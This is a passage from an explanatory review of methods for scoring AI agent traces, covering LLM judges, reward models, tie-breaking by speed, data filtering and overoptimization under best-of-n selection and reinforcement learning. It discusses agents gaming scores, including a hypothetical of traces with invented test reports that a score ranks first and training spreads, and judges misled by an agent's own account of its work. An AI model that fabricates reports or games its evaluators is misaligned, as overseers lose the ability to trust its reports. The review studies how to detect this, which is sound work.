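Wang and colleagues also controlled for length, so that a judge couldn't do well just by preferring longer or shorter traces. In six of the seven categories, the average lengths of preferred and rejected traces differ by about 5% or less. In the seventh, refusals of unsafe requests, rejected traces average 2,233 tokens (word fragments) and preferred ones 1,219.

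The next table shows the best result in each category. The reward models in the last column score one trace at a time.

| Category | Pairs | Best of 12 LLM judges | Best of 6 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 144 | 84.6% | 79.9% |
| Planning, single-turn, hard | 158 | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Planning, multi-turn, easy | 109 | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 73 | 68.8% | 66.2% |
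| Recovering from errors | 361 | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 84.8% | 58.5% |

Taking the best model in each row makes both groups look better than they are. The two groups score similarly on planning and error recovery. The judges score much higher on unsafe requests, and that gap looks real even though there are only 51 pairs and the margins of error are about 10 and 14 percentage points.

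Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. It fell most for judges that read both traces at once, probably because they have twice as much to read. The drop is plausible, but its size is uncertain because there are probably few pairs above 32,000 tokens. Even in the category with the longest traces, the average pair has only about 13,000.

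The panel's error rate matters for interpreting the accuracies. The human check of 291 pairs doesn't measure it, because the reported kappas compare the two people only with each other. Suppose the panel chose the wrong trace in 10% of pairs, and a judge matches the panel's labels 70% of the time. The judge is then right on 75% of pairs if its mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, but on only 60% if it repeats all of the panel's mistakes.

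### Scores tuned to predict success

Test results avoid this problem because no language model decides what counts as correct. Sahoo and colleagues tuned one version of their formula on test results, and it ordered about 77% of pass–fail pairs correctly. A simpler method, which compares a trace with each known successful run and keeps the best match, ordered 80.5% correctly, so the case for the more elaborate formula has to rest on what else it measures.

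The cutoff for a Lucky Pass also comes from test results. In the pilot traces, a score of 46.4 best separated passes from failures, so Sahoo and colleagues call a passing trace lucky if it scores below 47. But they found that cutoff with the version of the score tuned to predict success, then applied it to their separate quality score, which includes 10 points for passing. There's no particular reason the same number should separate good work from bad on a different scale.

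The share of passes classed as lucky, 10.7%, also depends somewhat on the method. It falls to 9.4% without the 15 valid but unusual runs. It was 8.3% when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the maps of known good routes from different runs, leaving out runs by the model being scored.

Some details suggest that engineers would classify the traces differently. The top-rated "Ideal" traces were more likely than Lucky Passes to contain regression loops (47.6% against 18.0%) and redundant steps (57.2% against 24.6%), partly because the Ideal traces were longer and more thorough. The analysis flags missing verification in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, yet only 57 of the 122 have no verification step.

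The paper's kappa of 0.933 is for labels of single steps, so it doesn't apply to the quality score. Software assigned the quality tiers and the types of Lucky Pass.

A score tuned to distinguish passing traces from failing ones can be a useful predictor of success, but its ranking of the passing traces against each other is an extrapolation. Some bad habits are about as common in passing traces as in failing ones. Blind retries, for example, appeared in 46.0% of passing traces and 44.9% of failing ones, so their presence would barely help a formula predict the test result, even though a reader might dislike them.

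### Breaking ties by speed

Pass/fail references also leave most pairs of traces tied. Diaz cut the share of tied pairs from about 75% to 35% by looking at how quickly each agent made progress. Counting only the progress at the end of the run left 49.7% of pairs tied.

Diaz proposes three versions. The strictest looks at the highest level of progress that one agent reached before the other. Another compares the agents at every level:

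preference = Σ (width of the progress band) × (1 if the first agent got there sooner, −1 if later, 0 if neither)

Suppose agent X is 60% done after 4 steps and finishes after 20, while agent Y is 60% done after 10 steps and finishes after 12. Success labels call this a tie. The strictest version prefers Y, which finished first. The version that compares every level gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of X, which was ahead for the first 60%. (The third version compares how long each stage took, and here it agrees with the second.)

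The share of model pairs with a statistically significant difference rose from 58% with success labels to 78% with the version that compares every level. None of the measures showed a false difference when Diaz compared runs of the same model as though they came from two different models, so the extra information isn't just noise.

Still, the preferences are based on speed rather than human judgment. Diaz's strongest test used simple simulated worlds, where making an ideal agent act more randomly produced a known order from best to worst. The new measures recovered 94–96% of that order, while success labels recovered only 12.8%. A slower agent is worse in those worlds, but Diaz acknowledges that speed isn't always desirable elsewhere.

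Given only success and step counts for the five passing runs on the Requests bug, all three versions would rank the 4-step run first, although that agent never tested its edit. They would rank the tidy 11-step run third. Sahoo and colleagues' quality score reverses those two positions, and Kendall's tau between the two orders is only 0.2. Both methods break every tie, but we can't tell which does it better without human ratings.

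### Judges that agree with each other

If people are too expensive, another option is to ask several language models and see whether they agree. ClawTrack is the most thorough attempt at this. It has 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and office work. A language model, normally Claude Opus 4.8, scores each turn of a trace from 0 to 1 on four qualities:

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 efficiency + 0.4 use of information + 0.2 verification)

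The process score of a trace is the average of its turns' scores. In one example, an agent had to find a university paper and work out the volume of a fish bag. It got the right answer in six turns but fetched an irrelevant page in the third. That turn scored 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.066, the other five scored between 0.63 and 0.94, and the trace scored 0.662.

The process score correlated with task success at 0.466. Wu and colleagues also report that the average scores of successful and failed runs were 0.945 standard deviations apart. If scores in both groups are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, a successful run scores higher than a failed one about 75% of the time, close to the figure for Sahoo and colleagues' formula.

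Wu and colleagues see the moderate correlation as a sign that the process score measures something separate from success. It may, but a noisy measure of success would also produce a moderate correlation. Distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence that the variation in the score not explained by success is more than noise.

Wu and colleagues had four language models score the same traces, and the scores had an average correlation of 0.81. They cite this agreement as part of their evidence and conclude that the scores come from the written criteria rather than the quirks of any one model.

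That shows the scores are not mostly random, but judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose 50% of the variance in each judge's scores reflects true quality, 31% is error that all the judges share, and 19% is each judge's own error. Any two judges then have a correlation of 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81, while each judge's correlation with true quality is √0.50 = 0.71. Averaging four judges' scores reduces only their separate errors, so the correlation with true quality rises only to 0.76.

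The same 0.81 would mean a correlation with true quality of √0.81 = 0.90 if the judges shared no error, and of 0 if error were all they shared. Agreement among judges therefore limits how closely the scores can track true quality, but doesn't show how closely they do.

The four judges could share errors for several reasons. They all read the same traces, including the agent's own account of its work, which misled the judges in Lù and colleagues' study. They also used the same criteria, so if the criteria for a task leave out something important, all the judges will miss it. Experts wrote the criteria for 40 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest from those examples, and people reviewed the results. The two Gemini models agreed most closely, at 0.87, which suggests that related models share some tendencies that don't come from the criteria.

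Wu and colleagues checked the judge against three experts, who scored 50 single turns on the four qualities using the judge's criteria. The correlation between the judge and the experts' average was 0.912 overall, and ranged from 0.886 for verification to 0.924 for goal alignment. With 50 turns, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation is about 0.81 to 0.93, so the agreement is strong.

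This is better human evidence than Sahoo and colleagues have, but it has two gaps. First, the experts followed the judge's criteria, so, as with Ji and colleagues' checklist, the result doesn't show that the criteria capture what people value. Second, nobody rated a whole trace. The process score averages the scores of a trace's turns, but a person might care most about the worst turn. If nine turns score 0.8 and the tenth scores 0, the average is 0.72, well above the 0.60 that ClawTrack requires for a pass. A separate task score gives zero for serious safety violations, but other bad turns can still have little effect on the average.

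### Filtering training data with the same score

A score can also be useful whether or not people agree with it. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 traces from other task collections and used them to train three Qwen3 models. They trained one version of each model on 5,000 randomly chosen successful traces and another on the 5,000 successful traces with the highest process scores. This comparison is better than one against training on the full data, because both versions used the same number of traces, all of them successful.

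| Model | Tasks passed: random, filtered | Average task score: random, filtered | Average process score: random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34, 44 | 0.326, 0.410 | 0.247, 0.372 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57, 73 | 0.479, 0.569 | 0.363, 0.517 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 67, 86 | 0.551, 0.637 | 0.407, 0.569 |

The pass figures are probably counts out of 229 tasks. The paper doesn't label them as percentages, and if they were, the largest filtered model would rank ahead of every frontier model in the study despite its much lower average scores.

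The gain in passed tasks is partly circular. A run passes only if its process score is at least 0.60, and the same score was also used to select the training data. A model trained to imitate traces that this judge scores highly would pass more often even if it were no better at the tasks.

The task score is a fairer test because it doesn't include the process score. It rose by 0.084 to 0.090 for all three models. This is the best evidence here that a trace score can identify which successful runs make better training data, though a language model also decides part of the task score.

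The filter may have changed the mix of tasks in the training data as well as the quality of the traces. Some of the data came from WildClawBench, which also supplied some of ClawTrack's tasks. If WildClawBench traces tended to get higher process scores, the filtered set would contain more of them, and the models would improve partly because they had trained on more tasks similar to ClawTrack's. Choosing the same number of traces from each collection for both versions would rule out that explanation.

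## Whether a higher rank score leads to better selection and training

Wu and colleagues' filtering experiment tested only one score, so it can't show whether scores that rank traces better also give better results in use. To answer that, a study would need to take several scores of different quality, compute a rank metric for each, and measure the outcome of optimizing against each one.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

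The first experiments of this kind, from 2024, used chat responses instead of traces. For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model's scores in turn as the true quality of the responses, in place of human ratings, and the other nine models' scores as imperfect estimates of it.

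They wanted to predict policy regret, the true quality that a developer loses by optimizing against an imperfect score. (The policy is the model that writes the responses.) Their estimate compares two improvements over the starting model:

share of gain kept = (quality using the imperfect score − starting quality) / (quality using the true score − starting quality)

If average quality starts at 2 and rises to 6 when the developer optimizes for true quality, but only to 5 when the developer optimizes for the imperfect score, the imperfect score yields 3/4 of the possible gain.

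Wen and colleagues optimized with best-of-n selection, using up to 1,280 responses per prompt, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each test metric and the share of gain kept.

| Test metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
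| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| NDCG, five responses | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |

The differences between tau, NDCG and accuracy are within the reported errors. Tau and accuracy should give the same result, since without ties each converts directly into the other. The gap between 0.665 and 0.656 presumably comes from rare ties or from the random choice of responses, so it roughly indicates the noise in the table.

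Using five responses instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy by 0.021 and 0.029, at least as much as changing the metric did. But five responses also need more labels. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotator mistakes, extra responses still helped with best-of-n, though the benefit soon shrank. The extra responses gave no significant advantage with PPO.

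The choice of test prompts could matter much more. For best-of-n on maths prompts, accuracy on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, even accuracy on maths had a correlation of only 0.15 with maths results.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The other 2024 experiment, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), ended with human votes. It used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The top response became the preferred one in a training pair, and a response from a random place in the ranking became the rejected one. The copies learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no new responses during training.

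Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, give or take about 10 points, and the untrained model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement.

Before training, Frick and colleagues tested each reward model on 16,038 earlier human votes about responses from 20 language models. Based on the published figures, pairwise accuracy on those votes has a Pearson correlation of about 0.71 with the final Arena score, while Kendall's tau has a correlation of 0.06.

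Wen and colleagues computed tau over five responses to one prompt, while Frick and colleagues computed it over the 20 language models, which may explain why tau did as well as accuracy only in Wen and colleagues' study. As with other system-level correlations, a reward model can get a high tau over language models even if it predicts single votes only slightly better than chance. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest tau of the nine reward models (0.84) and the lowest accuracy (56.6%), and the model trained with it scored only 1173. DPO learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so accuracy on single comparisons is the more relevant test.

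Nine reward models are too few for precise conclusions. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.08 to 0.93. Williams' test for the difference between 0.71 and 0.06 gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference could be due to chance, although there is good reason to expect a difference.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that training exploits any weak area. This is plausible, but they tried many combinations of metric and category on the same nine models, so some combination was likely to do well by luck.

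### A benchmark with a high NDCG and little predictive power

More recent work keeps the same basic design. Ma and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to link benchmarks to practical results, including RewardBench 2, relied on indirect evidence such as unrelated question sets or LLM judges without tailored criteria. Their benchmark, Personalized RewardBench, tests whether a reward model prefers the answer that suits a particular user. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model, then to train that model with PPO. An LLM judge graded the answers against each user's criteria.

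| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Grade, best of 16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

InternLM2-1.8B did little better than a coin toss on the benchmark but was almost as useful as the best reward model. InternLM2-20B had an accuracy of 65.9%, yet PPO training with it made the language model worse.

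Ma and colleagues call benchmark accuracy a "faithful predictor" of practical results. For PPO, they report an NDCG of 0.927 and a weighted tau of 0.479. As with best-of-n, NDCG is high mainly because the benchmark ranked the best model first. Ordinary tau is only 0.33 for PPO and 0.20 for best-of-n. With six items, tau between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.35, so neither value is distinguishable from chance. The paper's confidence intervals cover each model's accuracy over many answers, but not the uncertainty from comparing only six models.

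### Choosing among coding attempts

Studies of traces have mostly tested one score at a time, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of a trained reward model in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained the model, which they call a critic, on records of a coding agent working for real users. They split the records into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished.

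Only 4% of the segments had a label for code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged code. To use the rest, the researchers had the language model o3 mark which of 24 features appeared in each segment, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict both the features and whether all the code survived. They also added 4,238 traces from a collection of benchmark tasks.

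They tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified with eight attempts per task. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, keeping the highest-scored attempt gave a success rate of 73.8%, compared with 57.9% for a random attempt, a gain of 15.9 points. Selection can't change the result on the other 352 tasks, so the gain over all 500 is about 4.7 points.

Half the attempts came from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and half from one running on Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares three versions of the critic. The second column shows the chance that a passing trace scores above a failing one, apparently with all tasks pooled.

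| What the critic learned to predict | Pass–fail pairs in order | Gain, best of 8, both agents | Gain, best of 4, Sonnet only | Gain, best of 4, Opus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features and whether all code survived | 62% | +15.9 | +3.9 | +2.6 |
| Only whether code survived | 62% | +5.7 | +7.0 | −8.1 |
| Features and the exact share that survived | 62% | −12.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |

All three versions have the same pooled accuracy, so it could not have helped in choosing between them, even though one is far better than random selection and another is far worse.

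The last two columns suggest a reason. The first critic gained only 2.6 to 3.9 points when all the attempts came from one agent, but 14.8 points with four attempts drawn from both agents. Much of its success may therefore come from recognizing the stronger agent's traces, and the third critic may have preferred the weaker agent. The tasks differ between columns, so the comparison isn't exact. A rule that always picks the stronger agent would be a useful baseline. A developer with one agent shouldn't expect the 15.9-point gain.

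### Choosing traces to learn from

Wang, Chen and colleagues also used the critic to choose traces, then fine-tuned a model to imitate them. The base model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on the segments that the critic scored highest, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived. The critic's advantage over random choice is eight tasks out of 500, which could easily be luck. Where real outcomes were available, they seem to have been a better filter than the critic's scores.

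In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed formula on traces that had all passed. The formula combines seven measures, including whether the agent's actions match its stated intentions and whether it tries something different after an error. One measure computes Kendall's tau between the step number and the number of files the agent has recently touched, and gives a higher score when the number of files shrinks over time.

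From 38,382 eligible traces, they chose several sets of 1,024 and fine-tuned the same model on each.

| Training traces | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest scores, lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Highest grades from a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

Models trained on higher-scored sets did better, and trace length explains little of the difference. But the highest-scored set beat the random one by 14 tasks, and the standard error of that lead is about 2.8 points, as large as the lead itself, if we treat the two results as independent. The researchers also trained each model only once, which adds uncertainty. The 5.8-point gap between the highest and lowest sets is better evidence that the score matters. Grading the eligible traces with GPT-4o would cost about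 $2,750, while scoring the entire collection with the formula costs well under a dollar in computing time.

Li and colleagues also compared the score with human judgment. For each of 300 tasks, they took three passing traces, one each with a high, middle and low score. Software engineering students compared the traces in pairs without seeing the scores, and agreed with the score's ranking on 78.7% of the 724 pairs where the verdict didn't depend on the order of presentation. Counting the other 176 pairs as half correct lowers this to 73.1%. The traces in each pair had the same task and outcome, so neither can explain the agreement.

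The results call for caution because traces from separate score levels are easier to order than ordinary attempts. Only one student judged each pair, so there is no measure of how often students agree with each other to serve as a ceiling. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same pairs, and the tables show the same number of usable pairs for the model and the students in every category. Independent judges would rarely reverse themselves equally often, so the paper needs to explain how pairs were chosen for removal.

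Even so, people agree with this score to some extent, and it also seems to select better training data. The study compared human judgments with only one formula, so it doesn't show that a score with higher human agreement would select even better data.

### Pair accuracy and regret for robots

The broadest comparison on traces comes from robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that watch a robot's attempt at a task and grade its progress from 1 to 5. People had already verified the attempts' progress labels. Each model chose one attempt from each pool of 20, and regret is the average gap in human-verified progress between the best attempt in the pool and the chosen one.

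| Model | Pairs in the right order | Regret, best of 20 | Share of possible gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 85.5% | 0.60 | 57% |
| RoboReward-4B | 82.4% | 0.67 | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.1% | 0.63 | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 0.82 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.3% | 0.58 | 59% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.4% | 1.12 | 20% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 1.40 | 0% |

Across all 11 models, pair accuracy and regret have a correlation of −0.81, so models that ordered pairs better usually chose better attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the main exception. It had about the same pair accuracy as GPT-5.1 but much lower regret. Its regret was also only 0.02 lower than that of RoboReward-8B, which ordered 14 percentage points more of the pairs correctly. This difference in regret is negligible. If the test had 99 pools, which would fit the published averages, it amounts to two grade points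 in total.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 may rank mediocre attempts badly, which doesn't matter when only the top choice counts. Ties may also contribute, since several of the 20 attempts will often share the top grade.

Jeung and colleagues propose a check that needs no human ratings. They reworded each instruction without changing its meaning and counted how often a model gave the same video both a failing and a passing grade. This rate correlated with regret at 0.88. With 11 models, that correlation isn't clearly stronger than the one for pair accuracy, but the rate is much easier to measure.

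### When quality stops rising with the score

People usually rate an ordinary sample of traces, while best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favour traces with very high scores. Few of the rated traces score that high, so a correlation with human ratings may be weak evidence about the traces a developer will use.

Wen and colleagues start from a simple model of this problem:

score = quality + noise

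Suppose quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve. A high-scoring trace is then usually both good and lucky. If its score is c points above average, its expected quality is only d × c above average, where

d = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

Wen and colleagues computed the link between d and pairwise accuracy numerically. The bell-curve conversion used earlier gives it directly, because d is the square of the Pearson correlation between score and quality:

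d = sin²(π × tau / 2)

When tau is 0.50, d is also 0.50, so half of a selected trace's lead in score is noise. When tau is 0.20, about 90% of the lead is noise.

Under this model, selection still works, and a higher tau always means better selection. The expected quality of the chosen trace is the Pearson correlation times the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve, where n is the number of candidates. For a tau of 0.50, the correlation is 0.71, and the chosen trace is on average 1.01 standard deviations better than a random one with 8 candidates, 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. For any number of candidates, the developer gets 71% of the gain that a perfect score would give.

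Real scores can behave differently. In one of Wen and colleagues' cases, true quality hardly fell as best-of-n selection chose from more responses. When they used a different reward model as the truth, quality dropped noticeably for nearly all the imperfect scores, even those about as accurate as the scores in the first case. Frick and colleagues saw the same drop on a set of coding problems, where many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew towards 32. This is called overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. It can happen only if the errors have rare extreme values or depend on some feature of the response that selection favours, so independent bell-curve noise can't cause it.

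Suppose 1% of an agent's traces contain a convincing but invented test report, and the score always ranks these worthless traces first. About 2% of random pairs include one. If the score orders 75% of the other pairs correctly, it still orders 73.5% of all pairs correctly. Tau falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, but the effect on selection is much larger.

| Selection | Chance that the chosen trace has an invented report |
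|---|---|
| Random trace | 1% |
| Best of 8 | 8% |
| Best of 64 | 47% |
| Best of 1,280 | Nearly 100% |

If 1% of traces contain an invented report, a sample of 100 rated traces has a 37% chance of including none of them. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so invented reports that score highly could go from 1% of traces to most of them.

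Two of Wen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With PPO, test pairs predicted regret best when the better response was near the top of the true ranking, which is where training pushes the model. Prediction also improved when they penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, with the correlation rising from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one. However, the main experiment gave 0.61 without a penalty, so part of that increase may be noise.

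### Rating the traces that the score selects

The direct test for overoptimization is to collect fresh human ratings of the selected traces:

1. Have the agent make n attempts at each of a set of new tasks, and let the score choose one.
2. Show raters the chosen attempt and a random attempt at the same task, without the scores and in random order.
3. Compare the average difference in rating with the gain that the earlier correlation predicts.
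4. Repeat with a larger n.

Under the bell-curve model, the predicted gain from picking the top-scoring of n attempts is the within-task Pearson correlation between score and ratings, times the within-task standard deviation of ratings, times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With a correlation of 0.57, a standard deviation of one rating point and eight attempts, the predicted gain is 0.57 × 1 × 1.42 = 0.81 points. The formula needs no correction for disagreement between raters, because disagreement lowers the correlation and raises the standard deviation by the same factor.

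If people rate the chosen traces only 0.3 points higher than the random ones, the score works less well on top-scoring traces than on ordinary ones. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.14 points, small enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.81. One person would need about 117 hours to rate all 200 traces at 35 minutes each. If the ratings of chosen traces fall as n grows, the developer should use fewer candidates or fix the score.

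Jeung and colleagues' best-of-20 test comes close to this, because every attempt in their pools already had a human-verified label. But the attempts were recordings of agents that hadn't been trained to get a high score. Wang, Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues judged their final results by software tests, which don't measure whether a person would find the selected or newly trained agents' traces better.

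During reinforcement learning, people need to rate new traces at several points. A score that rises while human ratings stay flat or fall is a sign of overoptimization. Ratings of the original agent's traces can't be used to detect this, because the trained agent may have learned behaviour that the original agent never showed.
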